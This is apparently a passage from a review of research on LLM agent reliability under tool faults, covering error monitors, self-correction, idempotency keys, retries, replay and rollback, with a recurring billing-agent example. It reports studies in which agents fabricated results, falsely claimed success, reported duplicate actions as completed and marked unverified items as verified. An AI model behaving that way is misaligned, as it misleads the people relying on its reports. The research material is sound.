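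The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the LLM in the last stage, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Some of the gain may come from guidance to the agent rather than from checking answers. Once an error had appeared, the monitor also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to review every step, and could tell the agent what to do next.

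The monitor mostly missed truncated data, and fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Suppose a customer asks the billing agent for the total she owes, and the accounts system returns two of her four invoices. The agent adds the two amounts correctly, so recalculating gives the same result and the wrong total passes every stage. To catch this, the monitor would need information from elsewhere, such as a count of the customer's open invoices.

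### Whether reasoning helps

The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Kraishan compared three models that reason before answering against non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents produce only actions, without written reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

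Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan compared more reasoning with less. Kraishan's prompt told every agent to work step by step, so even the models without a separate reasoning phase could write down their thoughts between tool calls. The reasoning models had an additional budget of 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A little reasoning may give an agent the chance to question a result, and further reasoning may add little.

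The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after the fault, so a reasoning model that noticed a wrong value and worked around it without comment would count as having missed it.

The studies also tested different models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both, and neither study included the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kraishan used versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without reasoning. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3 and not statistically significant for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as plain text, so they never ran.

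Another experiment suggests that extra reasoning adds little. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, ran two DeepSeek-V4 models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The models completed 27 of 160 runs without extended reasoning and 27 of 160 with a reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens.

### Evidence that agents ignore

Agents have to notice their own mistakes as well as faults in their tools. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 long runs. After a first mistake, agents went on to fail the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, LLM judges found no sign that the agent had noticed the mistake. Agents usually noticed only after an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in about one run in seven.

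The agents that noticed their mistakes most often were not always the ones that recovered. On programming tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues explain that failing tests exposed errors the agents had not caught by reasoning. Agents that operated a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback about whether a repair had worked. The billing agent would resemble the terminal agents unless the company gave it a way to check its work, such as a tool for looking up a charge after making it.

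Agents sometimes receive evidence of an error and do not act on it. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

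In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

These figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any run that an agent rescued by acting on the evidence. The runs also come from older multi-agent systems, mainly Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, and an LLM annotated them.

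The LLM also judged which safeguards could have caught each error. It estimated that an independent judge that read the ignored evidence would have caught the error in 74% of cases, and checking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Nobody tested these estimates by rerunning the agents with the safeguards in place.

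Another result from Rahman and colleagues suggests that the figure for independent judges is optimistic. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best succeeded in only 27% of programming runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A judge may be able to stop a run without finding the exact step, but each of the six models either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failed ones. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the human labels, located mistakes better than all six. This suggests that developers can train error-finding separately.

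### The limits of self-correction

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent to review its own work. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, without outside information, this often fails to improve a model's answers and can make them worse. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models can repair an error when shown where it is, but struggle to find it themselves.

Agents may miss errors partly because of where the errors appear. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also presented an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the model's memory. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but flagged 87% of them when a copy appeared as a memory entry. In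 ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes produced a significant increase in how often the model flagged the error, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points.

This does not make self-correction easy, because the researchers already knew which claim was false, and finding it is the hardest part. Setting the claim apart with brackets or tags accounted for some of the improvement. The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so flagging more errors did not mean more correct answers. The experiment does show that a model's failure to mention an error is weak evidence that it cannot recognise it.

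### Checks outside the model

Panthi and Abdelfattah use ordinary code to detect when a step has gone wrong. Their program learns rules that held for every result in fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive, a status always comes from a short list, or one date never precedes another. When a new result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, though the agent may ignore it.

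On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of runs without the notes and 28.1% with them. In a separate comparison, the notes raised the completion rate by 15.0 points. A second LLM that reviewed every tool call before it ran raised the rate by 3.75 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The notes added 7% to the cost of a run, and the reviewer added 498%. The reviewer was adapted from another team's system, so the original might do better.

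Most of the improvement came from the list of alternative tools. When the researchers removed the list but kept the warning, completion fell to its level without any note, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A more detailed description of the problem made no detectable difference. These agents seem to have needed more help switching to another approach than diagnosing the problem.

Such a program catches only what its rules cover. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested one on faults modelled on real incidents, and it detected about 46% of them. It caught 83% of the errors in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 22% of those in ordinary text. For the billing agent, an invoice for minus 180 dollars would trigger a warning, but an invoice for 200 dollars that should be 180 would pass. Comparing the invoice with the amount in Maria's email would catch the error, but only if someone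 had thought to add that check.

False alarms also do harm. On 114 pairs of runs without faults, the program prevented five failures but caused five others. No experiment used a live system, where faults are much rarer and false alarms therefore matter more.

### Training on failures

Developers mostly train agents on examples of success, which give a model little chance to learn what to do when a tool breaks. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, took existing examples of tool use, inserted failures, and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. This produced more than 50,000 training examples. They then trained models to minimise

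*L* = *L*_SFT + *λ* · *L*_rec

where *L*_SFT measures how poorly the model predicts the text of successful runs, *L*_rec measures the same for the text that describes a recovery, and *λ* sets how much weight the recoveries get. During a run, the system also compares each error with a library of about 55 known failures and applies the remedy for the closest match.

Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 22% of failures before training and from 80% with the full system. Without the library, the trained model recovered from 49%, so training and the library both contributed. The model falsely claimed success after 19% of failures, down from 82%.

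The tests favour the method. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may score well partly because they learned GPT-5's habits. The researchers only approximated CRITIC, one of the rival methods, by giving it access to recovery instructions 70% of the time. The library also needs an error to match, so it cannot help when a value is wrong but plausible and nobody has flagged it.

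### How the error message reaches the model

Even when a tool reports an error, the agent may respond badly. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether the response depends on where the error appears in the conversation. In their tests, the right response to a temporary fault was to repeat the call. Five of six models did this in at most 37% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply, as it normally does, but almost always did it when the harness moved the error into a separate note.

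Removing the failed call from the conversation could make an agent keep trying a request that could never succeed. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped trying such requests 95% of the time. With the failed call removed and a note added to the user's original request, it stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note included an instruction to report the problem. With the failed call left in place and the same note in a new message, it always stopped. Woo and colleagues therefore adopted this arrangement, although it was not the best for every model.

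Advice from the harness raised the success rate on ToolMaze tasks with loud faults by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The harness has to recognise the type of error before it can give advice, and it gave the correct advice for only 30% of the loud faults in ToolMaze.

The notes also reduced fabrication in a small test with a coding agent. Each task required the agent to download data and save a result, but the server refused access. Without the notes, the agent wrote a made-up result file in 5 of 12 runs, whereas with them it reported the problem every time and wrote no file.

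For temporary faults, the note told the model that a retry "is expected to succeed". Woo and colleagues tested this advice on read-only tools and benchmark tools, and they warn against giving it for payments. If the payment service charged Maria's card just before the connection dropped, an agent following the advice could charge her twice.

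## Retrying an action without doing it twice

Suppose the billing agent requests the 180-dollar charge for Maria's invoice, and the harness reports a timeout. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have charged the card, but the connection dropped before the receipt came back. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the charge will go through later. If the agent gives up, the company may never get its money, but if it sends the request again, Maria may pay twice.

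The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payment company Stripe, calls this a classic problem of distributed systems that can arise with as few as two computers exchanging messages. If the connection never opened, the client can safely try again, but a timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time.

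### Idempotency and keys

*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, notes that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a reply arrives. In example code for a payment step, AWS switches off automatic retries so that the charge happens at most once. This protects the customer from being charged twice, but the invoice stays unpaid if the request is lost. The company wants an exactly-once effect, meaning one charge however many requests it takes.

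The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as performing it once. Some operations already are, such as setting Maria's address to a particular value. Charging her card is not, and doing it twice takes 360 dollars. For a charge, the client sends the same idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action, with every attempt.

Leach explains how a service handles a retry that carries the same key as the first request. If the first request never arrived, the service treats the key as new and makes the charge. If the service stopped partway, it finishes the work or restarts it from a clean state. If the charge went through, the service returns the saved receipt without charging again.

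Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the limits of these guarantees. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the first response under the key and returns it for every later request with that key. If the details of a later request differ from the original, Stripe returns an error. It may delete a key after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to retry with the same key and details for up to 24 hours, then stop and check the records to find out what happened. It also warns them not to switch to a new key while the outcome of the first request is unknown.

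If the company builds the key from the invoice number, all requests to pay invoice 4417 will share a key. This causes a problem if the bank declines Maria's old card, because Stripe saves the refusal under that key and the agent needs a new key to charge her new card. The harness should therefore change the key after a definite refusal, but only then. It should also store the key before it sends the first request, so that a crash can't lead to a retry with a new key, as in the double payment to Bob.

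### When a retry is justified

A client can also check whether its first request took effect, for example by listing Maria's recent charges. This check, called a read-back, may miss a charge that is still being processed, and some services take minutes to show a completed action.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified if either a key protects the request or the evidence shows that the first attempt has not taken effect and no longer can. An empty read-back is usually not enough to show this. The table applies their analysis to Maria's charge after a timeout and an empty read-back, and shows how many times she pays.

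| What the agent does next | First request got lost | First request is still on its way | Charge went through but doesn't show yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, a retry with a new key gives the right result, but only by luck. That guess would score well on a test that counted correct final states, and an agent that never retried would score well on a test that penalized duplicates. Liu and colleagues therefore score the decision separately from the outcome.

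In one experiment, three GPT-5.6 models were given a timeout, an empty read-back, the original key and a full description of how the service handles keys. Sol and Terra retried with the right key every time. Luna did so in all 40 trials when it saw only the right key. When the prompt also listed a wrong key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the wrong key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 trials.

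The trials covered only four software tasks, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Still, an agent's context can easily contain keys from other requests, for example in a tool's log. The harness can avoid the problem by attaching the key instead of leaving that to the model.

### Why checking first is not enough

If a service accepts no keys, the natural approach is to check and then retry only if the action hasn't happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that this can't guarantee a single effect when the first request may arrive late and nobody knows how late. The proof compares a request that got lost with one that is still in a queue:

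1. If the request got lost, the invoice gets paid only if the agent sends another. Suppose the agent's rule always leads it to do so within ten minutes.
2. Now suppose the first request is in a queue and will go through after 15 minutes. Until then, every check comes back empty, exactly as it would if the request had got lost.
3. The agent can act only on what it observes, so it sends another request within ten minutes in this case too.
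4. The second request charges the card. A few minutes later, the first one charges it again.

A more patient rule doesn't help, because a longer delay defeats it in the same way. In general, let *T* be the time within which the agent always completes the task if the first request got lost. Let *λ* be the time a completed charge takes to show up in a read-back, and *δ* the delay of the first request. The agent is then certain to cause a duplicate whenever

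*δ* > *T* + *λ*

If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + *λ* and then check what happened to the first request. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The agent can instead ask a person who can see what happened.

Li also proved that reusing one key is enough to ensure that Maria pays exactly once. Every copy of the request, including the one in the queue, carries the same key. The service acts on each key at most once, so she can't pay twice. The agent repeats the request until it gets a confirmation, so she pays at least once.

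This second proof assumes that the service stores the key for as long as a copy of the request might still arrive, and that it eventually confirms the charge. Stripe's service doesn't quite meet either assumption. It may delete keys after a day, and version 1 also saves server errors, so retries can keep returning the same error. The key still prevents a second charge while Stripe stores it, but the agent has to look up the outcome some other way.

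### How often agents act twice

Li built a test environment called LIMBO, with six simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. In most runs, one request went wrong in a chosen way, and a program compared the agent's actions with a complete record of their effects. Li ran 25,930 trials across nine models. Each task normally ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

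The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | about 70% |
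| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The strong models almost always handled a lost reply correctly because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. This check didn't work when the request took effect late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on a simulated LinkedIn, and the request timed out. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. The first post then appeared as well, and the agent reported the task as completed.

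All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services with a documented delay before new items show up. They waited out that delay, counting from the error, but the request hadn't taken effect yet.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent the duplicate. This explains why the weak and strong models did equally badly. In the quarter of runs without a duplicate, the action probably accepted a key or was naturally idempotent.

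These percentages measure how often agents duplicate actions after a particular fault, not in ordinary use. The models caused no duplicates in runs without a fault. A company would need to know how often its own services deliver requests late or twice before it could estimate the number of double charges.

Across all faults in which the action took effect, the strongest models caused duplicates in 28% of runs when they had a reliable read-back and in 13% when they had none. Without a read-back, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases, whereas with one they relied on it even though it couldn't detect a late request. The operator was simulated, always truthful and available within 15 minutes, so a company with a slower support desk might benefit less from having agents ask.

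The agents' reports usually gave no sign of a duplicate action. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate. Agents reported 90% of these runs as completed, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. If the company relied on the billing agent's closing note, it would usually miss a double charge until Maria reported it.

The instruction to do everything exactly once also made the agents look more careful. When Li removed it, the rate of duplicates after faults that a check can reveal rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the stronger models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. After late requests, the rate of duplicates rose from 58% to 71%.

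### Offering a key on every action

A tool contract is what a tool guarantees to its caller. It covers whether the tool accepts keys, whether the caller can read back the effects, and how soon they show up. In LIMBO's normal version, eleven kinds of action needed keys, but only card charges and one social media platform accepted them. Li then changed the contract so that all eleven accepted keys, and changed nothing else.

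Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% after late requests, and from 74% to 7% after double delivery. The agents had no instruction to use the keys beyond the tool descriptions, but they attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault.

The remaining duplicates came from misuse of the keys. Agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these caused a duplicate. In two more, the agent invented a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

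This is strong evidence for keys because the models, tasks and faults stayed the same and only the contract changed. But the services were simulated, and their keys never expired during a run. A real service might also handle keys less reliably than documented.

### What checking and waiting can achieve

Many existing services won't add keys soon, so the next best option is software that checks before any retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put such software between the agent and its tools. When a result is unclear, the software looks for the intended effect and allows a retry only if the effect is missing. It also sends keys to services that accept them.

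At the highest fault level, the program cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. Every run that used the program at this level counted as successful, including the 20% with duplicates, so duplicates can't be detected from the success rate alone.

In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, against 72% and 28% for the full program. The study used one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per setting in the main comparison, so differences this small could be chance, but the large drop in duplicates is more convincing.

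Extra checking adds little for strong models because they already check on their own. Li tested a safeguard that checked before retries, attached keys where services accepted them and blocked some unsafe repeats. It raised the share of runs that did every action exactly once from 59% to 76% for the weakest of four models, but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%. With GPT-6 Sol, it raised duplicates after late requests from 50% to 71%. The safeguard told the model that it would check before any retry, and the model asked the operator in only 3% of cases, down from 12%.

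Li also measured how long an agent would have to wait. One set of tests used a fixed delay of 90 seconds, and another used delays between 40 seconds and two hours. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything exactly once and the average simulated length of a run.

| Method | Fixed delay | Variable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
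| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys on every action, attached by the harness | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

Waiting therefore works very well if the delay is short and its limit is known. With the fixed delay, it even beat keys, because the agents didn't always use the keys properly. With variable delays, one run in six still produced a duplicate after an hour's wait. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail if some requests take longer.

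### Retries that the model never sees

The software that connects an agent's program to a service can also repeat a request, often retrying after a timeout before the model receives any error. Li simulated this with up to three automatic retries, which reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Strong models otherwise handle a lost reply almost perfectly, but the automatic retries created a duplicate before the model could check.

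Automatic retries are much safer when the software attaches a key. Stripe's libraries can generate a key and reuse it for each automatic retry, but this protects only the retries within one call. If the library stops retrying and the model requests the charge again, the library treats the request as a new operation and may generate a new key. Stripe tells developers to create and store their own key if their program may retry across separate calls or after a restart. An agent can do both, so the billing agent's harness needs its own keys even if the library also generates them.

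Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the July 2026 version, if the connection breaks during a reply, the client must send the request again with a new request ID, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request ID therefore can't serve as an idempotency key. If the tool has side effects, the client has to include the key in the tool's arguments, and the tool has to support it.

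MCP lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, but this is only a hint. A tool marked as safe to retry could still charge Maria twice. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) say clients should distrust these hints unless they trust the server that provides the tool. If safety depends on a hint being true, they recommend enforcing that guarantee elsewhere.

Li recommends that such standards include a common way to pass keys, a declared read-back for every action, and documented limits on how late a request can take effect and how long its effect takes to show up.

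### Recovery depends on when the fault strikes

An agent may fail a task after a fault because it couldn't have done the task even without the fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases from failures to recover by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. It measures recovery only on pairs where the normal run succeeded.

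In the main study, the fault was a reply lost after the action had taken effect. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. On tasks they could do, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time.

The main study used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the gap was larger in a later test with bigger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 81% of normal runs and GLM-5.2 in 78%. With simple retries, they recovered in only 21% and 22% of the tasks they could do.

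These figures reflect the retry procedure more than the models' judgement. The simple procedure repeated a failed call up to three times after any error, even though the action had already happened and repeating it could not help. Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicates in 66% of these runs. In Li's tests, where the model itself decided whether to retry, it caused duplicates in 14% of runs after faults that a check could reveal. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that retrying without checking caused many of the duplicates.

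Keys appeared to help less than in Li's study. In the main study, they raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, a gain of 10.7 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24. The interval is wide because there were only twelve tasks and the effect of keys varied greatly between them. Only three of the twelve services recognised a repeated key. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% on subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% on wire transfers. It stayed at zero on tasks whose service ignored the key, such as renewing a support contract.

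Sah and colleagues then made all twelve services support keys and tested the two larger models again. Recovery rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates in 960 runs with a fault. Most of the remaining failures happened before the agent had called any tool, because the model's response was empty or invalid. The average gain in the main study was therefore modest because few services supported keys.

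The timing of the fault also mattered. On four tasks with several steps, Sah and colleagues triggered the fault before the action changed anything, partway through, or after it had finished. They tested the two larger models and again counted only the tasks that the agents could do without a fault.

| Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retries | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where the service supports them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
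| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before the action has changed anything, a retry is safe and the method hardly matters. If it occurs after the action has finished, the agent needs to find out that the action succeeded. A fault partway through is harder to handle because a key for each call can't repair half-done work. In one task, an interrupted Git command left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Checking was enough in only one of the four tasks, where the agent found that a new version of a service was already running and continued from there. In the other three, the agent would have had to repair or remove the partial work.

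### What a better model can solve

For faults that a check can reveal, such as a lost reply, Li estimated that the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the tool contract for 30%. For late requests and double delivery, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. The harness made almost no difference in either case, but Li gave all the harnesses the same tools and similar instructions, which may have removed some of the differences between them.

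A better model can therefore solve the part of the problem that depends on checking, by finding out whether the action already happened before retrying, reusing the right key and reporting when the outcome is unknown. It can also do less harm when checking fails. After late requests, GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%, so the small share attributed to the model doesn't mean that all strong models behave alike. But when an agent avoids a duplicate by not retrying, someone else has to find out whether the work got done.

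If a service accepts no idempotency key and sets no limit on how late a request can arrive, no model can guarantee that an action happens exactly once. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent may never find out. Both cases need a change to the tool contract.

Charging Maria for her invoice is the most dangerous action, but also the easiest to protect, because payment services such as Stripe accept keys. The confirmation email may be harder to protect. If the mail service doesn't accept keys, the company has to choose between sometimes sending no email and sometimes sending two. A second email does little harm, so the harness could retry emails freely but retry a charge only with its original key. If Maria is charged twice anyway, the company can refund her, but she will be without the money until the refund arrives.

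## Undoing mistakes and resuming interrupted work

A refund is one way to recover from a double charge, but not every problem calls for one. Suppose the harness crashes after the billing agent has charged Maria's card and before it has sent the confirmation. The company has four options:

- It can restart the run from Maria's email. The new run has no memory of the charge, so the agent may charge her again.
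- It can resume the run from a log. The harness reloads the saved result of each step, including the receipt, and the agent goes on to the confirmation.
- It can roll the run back to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state, and let the agent try a different path from there.
- It can compensate, which means leaving the past as it is and taking a new action to offset it, such as a refund.

Resuming suits a run that was going well until something interrupted it. If the agent has made a mistake, resuming preserves the mistake, and the company needs to roll it back or take a compensating action.

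### What the billing agent can undo

| Action | Type | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email or the invoice | No side effect | None needed |
| Writing the closing note in the company's records | Reversible | Restore the earlier version |
| Charging Maria's card | Compensatable | Refund her, though she is without the money for a while |
| Sending the confirmation | Irreversible | Send a correction, though she may have acted on the first email |

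The last two types overlap, because a correction is also a kind of compensation. The important difference is how much harm remains afterwards. If the agent sends Maria's details to another customer, a later email cannot undo the disclosure.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (*SecondChance*, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated tasks, such as telecom customer service. They demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. They also traced 30 runs step by step. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. In nine others, they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible, and it was always when the agent took the wrong action. Faster detection would not have helped in those nine runs, so the agent needed a check before it acted.

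### Resuming from a log

Engineers call the standard method for resuming durable execution. The harness stores the result of each step somewhere that survives a crash. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning but supplies the stored results instead of repeating the steps:

1. The program requests Maria's email, and the harness returns the stored text.
2. The program asks the model what to do next, and the harness returns the model's stored reply, a request for invoice 4417.
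3. The harness returns the stored invoice and then the stored receipt, without contacting the payment service.
4. The program reaches the confirmation, which has no stored result, so the agent starts doing real work again.

This does not cover a crash that happens after the charge but before the harness stores the receipt. The log then contains a request with no result, as after a timeout, and the harness needs the original idempotency key to retry safely.

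Agent frameworks differ in how much work they repeat when they resume. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph saves its state after each round of steps and repeats every model and tool call after the checkpoint it resumes from. CrewAI by default saves its state when a task finishes, and it doesn't repeat finished tasks. If the company defined Maria's whole request as one task, a crash before the confirmation would probably send the agent back to a point before the charge.

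### Why regenerated requests break replay

Replay works only if the program makes the same requests in the same order as before. Ordinary software can meet this condition, but a model that generates its requests again may change their order or wording, and then the stored results no longer match. Storing the model's replies along with the tool results solves this problem after a crash, but not after a rollback, which is meant to let the model generate new replies.

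Zheng and colleagues tested how often this leads to double payments like the one to Bob. The agent repeated a payment to a simulated bank in all 10 trials where it was restored to just before the transfer, and in none of 10 runs without a restore. This was a small test of one model, and ordinary crashes would cause fewer duplicates because the researchers chose a checkpoint that made a repeat likely. But they reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once.

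### Sagas

Databases had a related problem long before agents. A long transaction holds on to data that shorter ones are waiting for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of small transactions that each take effect immediately. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the transactions, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are their compensations, and *T*ⱼ fails, the database runs

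*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁

Suppose the company gives the billing agent tools to reserve an invoice and to record a payment. *T*₁ reserves invoice 4417, *T*₂ charges Maria's card, and *T*₃ records the payment. If *T*₃ fails permanently, *C*₂ refunds Maria and then *C*₁ releases the invoice. The agent undoes the steps in reverse order because, if it released the invoice first, another process could charge Maria again before she was refunded.

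Unlike an ordinary transaction, a saga exposes its intermediate states, so Maria may see a charge that later disappears. The refund can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of agents. It pairs each operation with a compensating one and records the task's data, a log of operations with the model's stated reasons for them, and the dependencies between operations. If an airline cancels a flight, the system follows the dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings that it should also cancel. Separate agents with short contexts check the work, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to validate itself. The test cases include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating a wedding, so they provide little evidence about reversing real payments.

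In a saga, somebody has to define the compensating actions in advance. Agents are not yet good at working them out themselves. Dokme and colleagues had 12 models take over tasks just after an error. A full recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task, and doing no new damage. In tasks with a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully in 16% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 3%. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or where, made little difference to most of them. When given a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 27% of runs.

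These figures include errors that nobody could have fixed. On the customer-service and multi-turn tool tasks with a known fix, the best model recovered 54% of the time with a plan. Even so, the company would do better to write the refund procedure into the harness than to rely on the agent to invent one. It also shouldn't assume that an agent that completes a task has fixed its error. On one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

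### When later work depends on the mistake

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when a harness can redo one part of a task and keep the rest. In its example, an assistant checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data later turns out to have been out of date. The harness can redo the first part, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

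DART divides a task into subtasks. People define in advance where each one begins and ends and which of its effects allow a rollback. After a failure, DART certifies a point within the failed subtask as a place to restart only if it passes four tests:

- It belongs to one clearly identified subtask.
- The subtask had a complete result to hand over at that point.
- Restarting there would not reopen work outside the subtask.
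- The policy on side effects allows the rollback.

DART also blocks the rollback if a later subtask that used the failed one's output has already finished. If no saved point is acceptable, it reruns the whole task.

Suppose the accounts system returned $200 for Maria's $180 invoice, and the agent has charged her $200. DART would not redo the lookup alone, because the charge depends on it. Yang and colleagues treat rerunning the whole task as the safe alternative, but it is safe only if repeating the task's side effects does no harm. Here, a rerun could charge Maria another $180, so the company would have to refund her first.

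In tests on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks where the harness had to preserve later work, DART completed every task and typically repeated one or two actions. Rerunning everything also worked but repeated 16 to 29 actions, while returning to the start of the failed subtask never worked. A simpler method with fixed restart points also succeeded in two of the three domains, repeating four or five actions.

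In an audit of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers found no mistakes. Because the audit covered only 35 allowed rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%. DART handles only failures that produce a signal, so in the calendar example something else would have to detect the outdated data.

### Rewinding context and files together

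A rollback can restore only what the checkpoint contains. Wu and colleagues sort existing systems into three groups. LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the progress of the work. Coding agents such as Cline also save project files, and E2B saves an entire virtual machine with its running programs. None of them restores the state of an outside service.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, pair the agent's context with its files. Each time the model makes a decision, their system records

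*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the context and *s*ₜ is the state of the files. The agent has two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what followed each, and the other rewinds to a chosen checkpoint. The agent also writes a note on what it learned from the abandoned attempt. The harness then takes these steps:

1. It ends the current attempt.
2. It restores the files by reversing changes, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones.
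3. It restores the context from the log without repeating any model or tool calls.
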